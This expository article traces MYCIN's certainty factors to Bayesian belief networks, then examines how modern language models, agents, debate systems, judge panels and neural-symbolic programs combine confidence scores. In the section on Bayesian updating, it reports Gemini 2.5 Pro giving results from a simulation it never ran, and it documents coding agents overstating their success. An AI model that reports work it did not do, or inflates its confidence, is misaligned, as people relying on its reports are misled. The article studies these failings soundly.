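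The resemblance extends to chains of rules. If the causes are uncertain but independent, the correct calculation first multiplies each pᵢ by the probability of its cause, just as MYCIN multiplied a rule's CF by the certainty of its premise. Lucas (2001), in *Certainty-factor-like structures in Bayesian belief networks*, argued that the noisy-or and the related noisy-and "appear to be reinventions" of MYCIN's combining functions, and that critics had therefore underrated the model. But Henrion and colleagues credit the noisy-or to work that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1950, a quarter of a century before certainty factors, so it is doubtful that MYCIN's version came first.

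The noisy-or uses the formula to predict an effect from its causes, and Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each cause once the effect is observed, whereas MYCIN applied the formula directly to the evidence for a hypothesis. The noisy-or also assumes that each cause can act alone and that whatever stops one cause from working is unrelated to whatever stops another. A drug that suppresses a fever caused by an infection does not fit, because under the formula an extra cause can only make the effect more likely.

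Heckerman and Shwe (2013), in *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults*, a 1993 paper, measured how much the direction matters. They used the knowledge base of QMR, a program for internal medicine with about 600 diseases, 4,000 findings and 40,000 links between them, and 20 difficult published cases in which an autopsy had established the diagnosis. They compared three methods that used the same underlying probabilities. The first was a noisy-or network. The second updated each disease separately with likelihood ratios, which they described as equivalent to MYCIN's accumulating function. The third, simple Bayes, assumed that the patient had exactly one disease.

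In the first case, the network gave five diseases a probability above 0.5. The MYCIN-like method did so for 43 of the network's 50 most likely diseases, because it did not lower one disease's score when another could explain the same finding. Simple Bayes put none above 0.5. Overall, the network agreed best with the autopsies, although simple Bayes did better on some patients who had only one disease. The network still made large errors, ranking the correct diagnosis 74th, 116th and 212th in three of the 20 cases.

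### Numbers on rules and numbers on states of the world

In *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988), Pearl called the two ways of using numbers extensional and intensional. In an extensional system, such as MYCIN, the number belongs to a rule. "If A then B, with strength m" is an instruction to change the belief in B by a fixed amount whenever the program establishes A. In an intensional system, the number describes a set of possible states of the world. P(B | A) = m means that states where B is also true make up a share m of the total probability of the states where A is true.

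The second kind of statement does not specify what to do when A and something else are both known. Dechter's course slides *Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013), based on Pearl's book, use the example of wet ground. If wet ground suggests rain, an extensional program raises its belief in rain whenever it finds the ground wet, even if a sprinkler has been running. An intensional program has to work out the probability of rain among the states where the ground is wet and the sprinkler is on, which can be very different from the probability given wet ground alone.

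Extensional systems need less computation because each rule uses only its own premise. A program that checked every state would have to consider 64 for Holmes's six variables and more than a billion for thirty. Belief networks became practical when researchers found ways to compute the intensional answer without listing every state.

### Exact calculation

Pearl's method works on a network in which only one path connects any two variables, regardless of the direction of the arrows. Each variable has two lists of numbers, one for the support it gets from its causes and one for the support it gets from its effects. Multiplying the matching entries in the two lists and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the variable's probabilities.

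Pearl's example is a murder with three suspects. Before anyone examines the weapon, the probabilities that each suspect held it last are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One laboratory rates how well the fingerprints match each suspect as 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and a second, working independently, reports 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Multiplying the two reports gives the support from the effects, which is 0.24, 0.30 and 0.45. Multiplying this by the initial probabilities, which are the support from the causes, and rescaling to sum to 1 gives updated probabilities of 0.52, 0.32 and 0.16.

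Variables next to each other in the graph exchange messages, and the message to a neighbour leaves out whatever came from that neighbour. This prevents the circular reasoning in Henrion's example of the cat and the allergy. It also explains why the newscast affects burglary in the right way. The two phone calls are together 20 times as likely if the alarm is sounding. The alarm therefore passes to "burglary" a comparison between two weighted sums:

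- if there was a burglary, 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 1 = 19.05
- if there was no burglary, 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.19

Before the newscast, the ratio is 16. The newscast raises the probability of an earthquake to 0.57, so the chance of an alarm without a burglary rises from 0.01 to 0.12. The second sum becomes 3.26, the first barely changes, and the ratio falls to 5.9. If nobody has phoned, 1 replaces the 20, both sums equal 1, and the newscast has no effect on the probability of a burglary.

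The time this takes grows only in proportion to the number of variables, but most real networks have more than one path between some variables. Suppose an earthquake might also prompt Mrs Gibbons to phone directly. Evidence from her call then reaches "earthquake" by two routes, the situation in which PROSPECTOR counted evidence twice. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter (1988), in *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures*, solved this by passing messages between groups of variables:

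1. Link any two parents that share a child, then ignore the direction of the arrows.
2. Add links until every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut across it.
3. Collect the variables into groups in which every member is linked to every other, and arrange the groups in a tree.
4. Pass tables of numbers along the tree in both directions, until each group holds the correct joint probabilities of its own variables.

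With the extra arrow, Holmes's network has four groups: burglary, earthquake and alarm; earthquake, alarm and Mrs Gibbons's call; earthquake and newscast; and alarm and Watson's call. Their tables have 24 entries, compared with 64 joint states for the whole network. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter developed the method for electromyography, the diagnosis of nerve and muscle disorders from electrical signals. According to Henrion and colleagues, the program HUGIN could produce a diagnosis in under five seconds from MUNIN, a network of about 1,000 variables for such disorders.

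### The costs

The amount of calculation depends on the largest group of variables, and the table for a group of 30 yes-no variables has over a billion entries. Greg Cooper, who had helped test the rounding of MYCIN's certainty factors, proved that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every network would also quickly solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. His proof turns a logic puzzle into a network, with a coin toss for each unknown and a final variable that can be true only if the puzzle has a solution. Calculating the probability that this variable is true therefore shows whether a solution exists.

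The result concerns the worst case, and MUNIN shows that large networks can be manageable, but QMR's network was not, at least for hard cases. Heckerman and Shwe knew of an exact method that was efficient for up to 15 positive findings, but their patients had between 18 and 51, so they approximated the answer by random sampling. This took up to three hours per case, while the MYCIN-like method took less than a second.

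Somebody also has to design the graph, and putting the variables in a poor order can make it larger and harder to understand. If Holmes lists the phone calls and the newscast first, then the alarm, earthquake and burglary, and makes each variable depend on the earlier ones that matter, he needs 23 numbers instead of 12. He also needs an arrow from the earthquake to the burglary, which makes no causal sense. Heckerman recommends drawing arrows from causes to their immediate effects, which almost always gives a correct graph but helps only where people know the causes.

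Even a good graph can need many probabilities. When Heckerman and the pathologist Bharat Nathwani extended Pathfinder to more than 60 diseases and 100 features, Nathwani would have had to supply almost 10,000 probabilities, even with all the features treated as conditionally independent. He found it hard to judge how a feature distinguished all the diseases at once, but easy to compare two similar diseases. Heckerman therefore had him draw a small network for each similar pair, and proved that a program could merge these into one consistent network. For each feature, Nathwani also grouped the diseases that the feature did not distinguish, and gave one set of probabilities per group. Heckerman took about a year to develop these techniques, whereas an EMYCIN user could enter a rule and a CF on the first day.

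### The 1992 review and what survived

Heckerman first worked out a probabilistic interpretation of certainty factors in 1985, while he was a teaching assistant on Shortliffe's course. He was nervous about Shortliffe's reaction, but Shortliffe was gracious and gave him papers to help him prepare the work for publication. Heckerman recalls that critics of probability were still in the majority, and that their main remaining objection was that nobody had built a successful probabilistic expert system. Pathfinder, which performed better with Bayes' theorem than with rival methods, helped to answer that objection.

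In 1992 Heckerman and Shortliffe published *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, a review of the certainty-factor model Shortliffe had invented. They recommended belief networks, which they described as similar in form but firmly based on probability theory. They claimed only that belief networks overcame "many of the limitations" of certainty factors and were a "promising approach" to building expert systems.

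Commercial software changed more slowly than research. In July of the same year Schocken and Wang still described certainty factors as widely used. A company with a working rule base could not convert it by changing the formulas, because the rules did not contain the priors or the arrows between causes and effects that a network needs. Lucas wrote in 2001 that researchers and developers had stopped considering the certainty-factor model and often called it merely historical. Dechter taught students in 2013 that all current frameworks for uncertainty were intensional. MYCIN's accumulating formula was still in everyday use then, in the noisy-or tables of belief networks.

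## Where do AI systems today combine confidence numbers of unclear meaning?

Four kinds of AI system now use confidence numbers of unclear meaning. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, output confidence numbers with their answers. Agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as web search, pass these numbers between steps and to other agents. Panels of models that grade answers merge their verdicts into one. Neural-symbolic systems feed a neural network's outputs into logical rules. Designers usually present the result as the probability that an answer is correct, and several of the rules for combining the numbers are the ones MYCIN used.

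### Two judges that each give 0.8

Suppose two AI judges read an answer and each gives a confidence of 0.8 that it is right. MYCIN's formula for accumulating evidence combines these into 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.96.

Under Bayes' theorem, the result depends on the prior, which here is the share of answers that are right before any judge reads them. If each judge's 0.8 is a posterior probability, it equals odds of 4 to 1, which already include the prior odds. Multiplying the two judges' odds would count the prior twice, so if their evidence is conditionally independent, the final odds are 4 × 4 divided by the prior odds.

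| Prior | Likelihood ratio behind each 0.8 | Probability after both judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

When 95% of answers are right, a judge's score of 0.8 is evidence against an answer, and two such scores from independent judges make the answer slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If the second judge just repeats the first, the probability is 0.80 whatever share of answers is right.

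MYCIN's 0.96 is correct under Heckerman's translation, where it stands for a likelihood ratio of 25. That ratio raises a prior probability of 0.5 to 0.96, but a prior of 0.1 to only 0.74. A designer who shows users 0.96 as the chance that the answer is right assumes that half of all answers are right, that the judges are independent and that each number measures a change in belief.

### Percentages that language models state

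The easiest way to get a confidence number from a language model is to ask for one. The usual test of such numbers is calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 four-option questions to 15 models, three times each, and asked each model for an answer and its confidence as a percentage. It graded them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Somebody who guesses at random and reports 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105, but five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, about what a model would score if it always claimed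 certainty and was wrong 37% of the time.

Some questions were unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The better models defaulted to a stated probability of 25% for these, although they guessed right far more often. The 25% seems to come from the number of options rather than an estimate of their own accuracy, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues warn that stated probabilities may partly reflect how a model follows instructions.

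*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that models were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from every percentage would not correct them. The confidence that small models state may be almost uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

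The models may contain better information about their accuracy than their stated percentages reflect. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a signal in the models' internal activity that tracks accuracy well but is almost unrelated to the pattern that controls the stated percentage. Adjusting the output to match the internal signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

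A designer can instead use the probability that the model assigned to the words it wrote, but that number depends on the exact wording as well as the answer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer. The model divides its probability among the three, so each can have a low probability even when the answer is not in doubt.

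Training can make a model's stated confidence less or more accurate. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, can worsen calibration. It proposes having the model predict how often it will answer a question correctly and scoring that prediction against repeated attempts. The scoring would use a rule such as the Brier score, which a model can minimise only by reporting its true chance of answering correctly.

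### Do the numbers obey Bayes' theorem?

Calibration compares numbers with outcomes. Numbers can also contradict one another, as PROSPECTOR's did, and a designer can detect this without knowing any outcomes.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in three models' forecasts of political, economic and other events. They checked whether the probabilities of rival outcomes added up to 1, whether a narrow outcome got a higher probability than a broader one that included it, and whether two descriptions of the same event got the same probability. When each question was asked in a separate chat, the failure rate was above 50% for almost every model and check. When the questions were asked in a single chat, it fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The models could apply the laws of probability to numbers within a chat,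 but their probabilities were not consistent from chat to chat. A system that runs each agent or judge in its own chat is therefore likely to collect numbers that no single probability distribution fits.

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested how seven models update their probabilities as they see more of a patient's record. Each model gave a probability of diabetes after seeing part of the record (the prior) and another after seeing the rest (the posterior). It also gave the probability of the new findings with and without diabetes. Any three of these four numbers determine the fourth, as with the four numbers that PROSPECTOR's experts gave for each rule. The average squared difference between the stated posterior and the one calculated by Bayes' theorem ranged from 0.06 to 0.25 across the models, which corresponds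 to a gap of roughly 24 to 50 percentage points. For every model except GPT-4o, the stated posterior predicted the diagnosis less well than both the calculated posterior and the prior. When the models were asked to bet on a prediction market, at most 79% of any model's bets were on the side favoured by its own stated probabilities.

Those diabetes answers were single characters, which left the models no room to write out any arithmetic. To measure how much that matters, Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight protein classes and six experiments, and gave the models the prior and all the probabilities they needed. Models that had to answer at once ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true class than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. Newer models came close to the exact posterior when their reasoning modes let them write out intermediate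 steps first. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed to simulate but reported results from a simulation it had never run. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

Some errors come from the prior rather than the updating. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that models shown the flips of a biased coin updated roughly as Bayes' theorem requires, but started from a poor prior. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain found that Llama 3.1 70B neglected how common different poker hands are, and that its beliefs stayed closer to what the cards alone implied than to what the opponent's actions showed. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues found that, among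 models not yet trained to follow instructions, the larger and more capable ones updated more consistently.

Researchers have also trained language models to update on new evidence. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, learns which one the user chose, and repeats this for five rounds. A Bayesian program that keeps a probability for each of 624 possible sets of preferences is right 81% of the time after five rounds. Gemma 2 9B was right 37% of the time, barely above chance. Further training on the users' actual choices raised this to 61%, and training on the Bayesian program's guesses, many of them wrong, raised it to 76%. The guesses probably taught more because each one depended only on evidence available in that round, whereas some of the right answers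 could not have been worked out so early. The skill carried over to recommending hotels and to a shopping task with real products.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined what the models had learned from this training. The model that learned from the Bayesian program agreed with the program's best choice 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model that learned from the right answers. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either model. The researchers could also read approximate beliefs about the user's preferences from the middle layers of the network, and transplanting the Bayesian-trained model's beliefs into the other model improved its recommendations. This is good evidence of real updating, but on a task where a short program can calculate the exact answer.

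### Confidence along the steps of an agent

An AI agent booking a trip may search, compare prices, fill in a form and pay, with a confidence score for each step. To score the whole run, designers take the last score, the average, the lowest or the product. MYCIN took the minimum for conditions joined by "and", and multiplied along a chain of rules.

Ten steps with a confidence of 0.9 each give 0.9 by the first three of these methods and 0.35 by the product. If the run succeeds only when every step does, its true probability of success could be anything from 0 to 0.9, even if every step's 0.9 is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues proved the general point with a coin. Suppose two steps each succeed when the same coin lands heads. A confidence of 1/2 is right for each step, and the product is 1/4, but both steps succeed half the time. If the second step succeeds on tails instead, the product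 is still 1/4 and the run never succeeds. For any two steps with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Multiplying the numbers for each step gives the exact probability that every step succeeds if each number is the probability that a step succeeds given that all the earlier steps succeeded. Early mistakes tend to cause later ones, which makes the correlation ρ positive and the product of the steps' unconditional probabilities too low. Neither product is right for an agent that can retry, because its run can still succeed after a step fails.

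*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the rule for combining step scores can matter more than the method that produces them. More elaborate rules do not necessarily work better. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) tested a family of rules that square each step's uncertainty, average the squares with various weights for the steps, and take the square root. It measured the chance that a successful run gets a higher score than a failed one, which is 0.5 for random scores. These rules averaged about 0.43, while the best simple rule reached 0.53. Picking the best simple rule for each model and type of task in hindsight gave only 0.62.

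Asking an agent for its confidence in a whole run avoids the need for a rule to combine separate confidence numbers, but the agent is still overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), coding agents attempted 100 difficult software tasks, then another agent running the same model reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it worked.

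| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Taking the lower of two estimates, one made before the work and one after, reduced the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the error more, to 0.30 for GPT and 0.24 for Claude. Working through a task doesn't reliably correct the estimate either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that when models were asked for their chance of success after every tool call, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on.

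### Confidence passed between agents

Lin and colleagues note that when one agent accepts a confident claim from another, it inherits the uncertainty behind the claim, often without knowing where the claim came from. The same thing happened in the Mr Holmes example, where the principle of detachment let the rules pass on a belief in the alarm without its source.

Some systems have agents debate an answer and give more weight to the more confident agents. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that this moves a group towards the correct answer on average if more confident answers are more often right. That condition can fail. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), between 78.5% and 95.6% of agents' confidence scores were exactly 100, depending on the model, and the correlation between confidence and correctness before any discussion was between 0.02 and 0.17. One model's confidence averaged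 98.1 on a set of hard arithmetic problems, of which it got 14.4% right. Calibrating the scores before they are used can help. In one pairing of models in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025), debate accuracy was 0.835 with calibrated scores and 0.801 with raw scores.

Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, combine two agents' scores more carefully. They first recalibrate each agent's scores on examples with known answers. A debated answer then replaces the agent's original one only if the debate has raised its confidence by more than a set amount. If the two agents agree, with confidences c₁ and c₂, the combined value is

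c₁c₂ / [c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)]

If two agents agree, the system adds the log odds of their confidence scores, so two scores of 0.8 give 0.94. If they disagree, it keeps the more confident answer and subtracts the log odds of the other, so 0.8 against 0.6 gives 0.73. This is Bayes' theorem with a prior of 0.5. Elahi and colleagues applied the same formula to college-level multiple-choice questions, where the prior is usually lower. If four options are equally likely at first, two independent scores of 0.8 for the same option should give 0.98 instead of 0.94, because two agents that are both wrong will often pick different wrong options.

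On their data, however, the formula produced overconfident scores, because agents that have discussed a question share evidence and errors. They correct this by multiplying the combined log odds by a number w between 0 and 1, fitted to the known examples. With a w of 0.75, two scores of 0.8 give 0.89, and with a w of 0.5 they give 0.80, as if the second agent had only repeated the first. Across 30 pairs of models, the method ranked right answers above wrong ones better than a single model or an ordinary debate did. Because w is the same for every question, it corrects the size of the numbers but does not affect that ranking.

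### Panels of AI judges

Developers often have several models grade an answer and take the majority verdict. This method uses no explicit confidence formula, but the argument for adding judges depends on their errors being independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent the judges' mistakes were. The judges were nine models from seven families. They classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. If the judges had made independent mistakes at their actual error rates, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item.

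Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, 0.391, into an effective number of independent votes with a formula from survey sampling:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more such judges could never raise the number of effective votes above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would be expected to be right 99.99% of the time. Methods that weight judges by accuracy or estimate each judge's error patterns closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one, even when given the correct labels. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, because people often disagree about such sentences. But Kohli also found only about two effective votes when the task was to pick the better of two responses.

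If the two judges in the example are each right on 80% of yes-no questions and their errors have the same correlation of 0.391, they are both right 70% of the time and both wrong 10% of the time. When they agree, they are right 87% of the time, compared with 94% if their errors were independent.

### Neural networks joined to logical rules

Neural-symbolic systems are the modern systems most similar to MYCIN, because they attach numbers to the conditions of explicit rules. The numbers come from a neural network instead of a doctor. These systems differ from one another mainly in whether the numbers are probabilities or degrees of truth.

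ProbLog is a logic programming language in which facts have probabilities, and in its extension DeepProbLog a neural network supplies them. ProbLog calculates the probability of a conclusion by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of facts from which the rules derive it. Fuzzy systems such as Logic Tensor Networks combine degrees of truth using one formula for "and" and another for "or". *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) observes that fuzzy logic offers a choice of such formulas, while probability theory has one standard form.

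Suppose a program uses a network to read two handwritten digits and must add them. The network gives the first digit a probability of 0.8 of being a 3 and 0.2 of being an 8, and the second a probability of 0.4 of being a 3 and 0.6 of being an 8. The table compares the probabilities with the results of three common pairs of fuzzy formulas.

| Sum | Probability | Minimum and maximum | Product, with MYCIN's X + Y − XY for "or" | Łukasiewicz: max(0, X + Y − 1) and min(1, X + Y) |
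|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 11 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

MYCIN's formula gives a slightly too low value for 11 because it treats "3 and 8" and "8 and 3" as separate facts that could both be true. All four methods rank 11 first, so a program that only names the sum would give the same answer with any of them. A program that must refuse to answer below a confidence of 0.5 would refuse only with the Łukasiewicz formulas.

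Fuzzy formulas are popular partly because they are fast to compute. Two digits have 100 possible combinations, but two ten-digit numbers have 10²⁰, so an exact probabilistic program that adds them needs some way to avoid listing every combination. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) calls much of the use of fuzzy logic in this field relatively naive, because designers typically use it as a continuous substitute for true-or-false rules and not to describe vagueness.

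Researchers also disagree about independence assumptions in probabilistic systems. Suppose a network gives "the light is red" and "the light is green" separate probabilities, and a rule requires exactly one to be true. If each has a probability of 0.5 and the two are treated as independent, the rule holds only half the time. It always holds only when one colour has a probability of 1 and the other 0, so training the network to obey the rule pushes it towards certainty even when the picture is blurred. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) study the harm the independence assumption can do in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, while another paper is titled *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025). *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) resolves most of the dispute by distinguishing a language from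 the models people write in it. DeepProbLog starts from independent random choices, but its rules can derive dependent facts from a shared choice. With a single choice of colour, the network could stay at 0.5 for each and still satisfy the rule every time. The objection applies to programs whose author has made the predictions separate.

### Five checks for a designer

The disputes over MYCIN and PROSPECTOR suggest five questions to ask of any system that combines confidence numbers. The table gives the usual answers for the four cases.

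| Question | Stated percentages | Agent steps and debates | Judge panels | Neural-symbolic rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief or update? | Belief | Belief, though log-odds formulas turn it into an update | Usually a vote | Belief with ProbLog, degree of truth with fuzzy formulas |
| What prior? | Unstated | 0.5 in the log-odds formula | None in a majority vote | The mix of cases in the network's training data |
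| Dependent sources? | Yes, if one model answers repeatedly | Yes | Yes | Only as the program's author specifies |
| Does order matter? | It can within a chat | Yes for steps | Not if the judges work separately | No |
| Sensitive to exact values? | At a fixed threshold | Often | Mainly in close votes | Often not, if only the ranking counts |

A designer can test whether a judge's number is a degree of belief or an update by changing the base rate in the prompt and keeping the evidence the same. If the stated share of correct answers in a batch rises from 50% to 95%, a degree of belief should rise and a likelihood ratio should stay the same. A number that falls, or changes by an arbitrary amount, is not safe to use in formulas meant for either one.

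A formula for combining scores has an implicit prior, which is the score that leaves the running total unchanged. When the formula adds log odds, that score is 0.5, so it treats 0.5 as no evidence. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, GPT succeeded on 35% of tasks, so a calibrated score of 0.5 there would be evidence of success. Two independent scores of 0.5 should raise the probability to 0.65, but the log-odds formula leaves it at 0.5. Subtracting the log odds of the base rate once for every source after the first corrects this.

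Measuring the dependence between two judges requires labelled examples. If each judge is wrong on 20% of items and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on 4% of items, and any excess indicates how much evidence they share. It is better to count these joint errors separately for right and wrong answers, because conditional independence has to hold within each group.

A designer can test whether the order of evidence affects a model's answer by shuffling the evidence, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did, and can also ask the same question in a fresh chat. Filbry and colleagues cite earlier findings that models weight evidence by its position in the conversation. *From Drift to Coherence* describes a related fault. When a model answers the same question repeatedly, its probabilities shift at first, although its own answers are not evidence.

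A designer can see how much the exact values matter by repeating the rounding test that Clancey and Cooper ran on MYCIN's meningitis rules and counting how many decisions change. The result depends on the kind of decision. If a company always sends the least certain tenth of answers to a human reviewer, Elahi and colleagues' discount w never changes which answers it sends. The discount does matter if the company sends every answer below 0.9, because this answer drops from 0.94 to 0.89 and is then sent for review.

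### When an unprincipled score is good enough

A combined score does not need a clear meaning if the designer has past cases with known outcomes. The designer can use the formula only to sort the cases, look up how often the system was right when its score was about 0.96, and report that frequency instead. For the two judges with correlated errors, where half the answers are right, this would replace MYCIN's 0.96 with 0.87.

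Recalibrating scores can work very well. Kaddour and colleagues found that Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve from scores to outcomes, reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, far better than the bug-finding prompt did. Elahi and colleagues recalibrate every score before combining them, and *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) fits one confidence score for a whole agent run to features of all its steps, without a theory of how the steps' uncertainties should combine. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (2026), Chen, Jörke and colleagues found that language models' rule-of-thumb updates often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation from the models' own probabilities, which suggests that those probabilities were wrong. Pal and colleagues found the reverse on the diabetes records, so a designer has to test both methods on the task at hand.

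Recalibration cannot add information, though. A program that gave every GPT solution to a coding task a 35% chance of success would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which solutions to check. GPT's own estimates were not much better for that purpose, since a successful solution got a higher score than a failed one only 58% of the time, and Platt scaling does not change that ranking.

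The fitted frequencies also hold only for the mix of cases that produced them. If the share of right answers falls from 50% to 20%, the same agreement between the two judges implies a 0.63 probability that the answer is right instead of 0.87, but the displayed score does not change. Adding a third judge or replacing the model behind one of them also requires new labelled cases, so the system loses the modularity that made rules attractive. *Agentic AI Orchestration Should Be Bayes-Consistent* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving the models as they are and having the program that directs them keep explicit probabilities, update them by Bayes' theorem and use them to choose the next action. Such a program could adjust to a new base rate by changing one number, but it would still need an estimate of how much its sources repeat one another.
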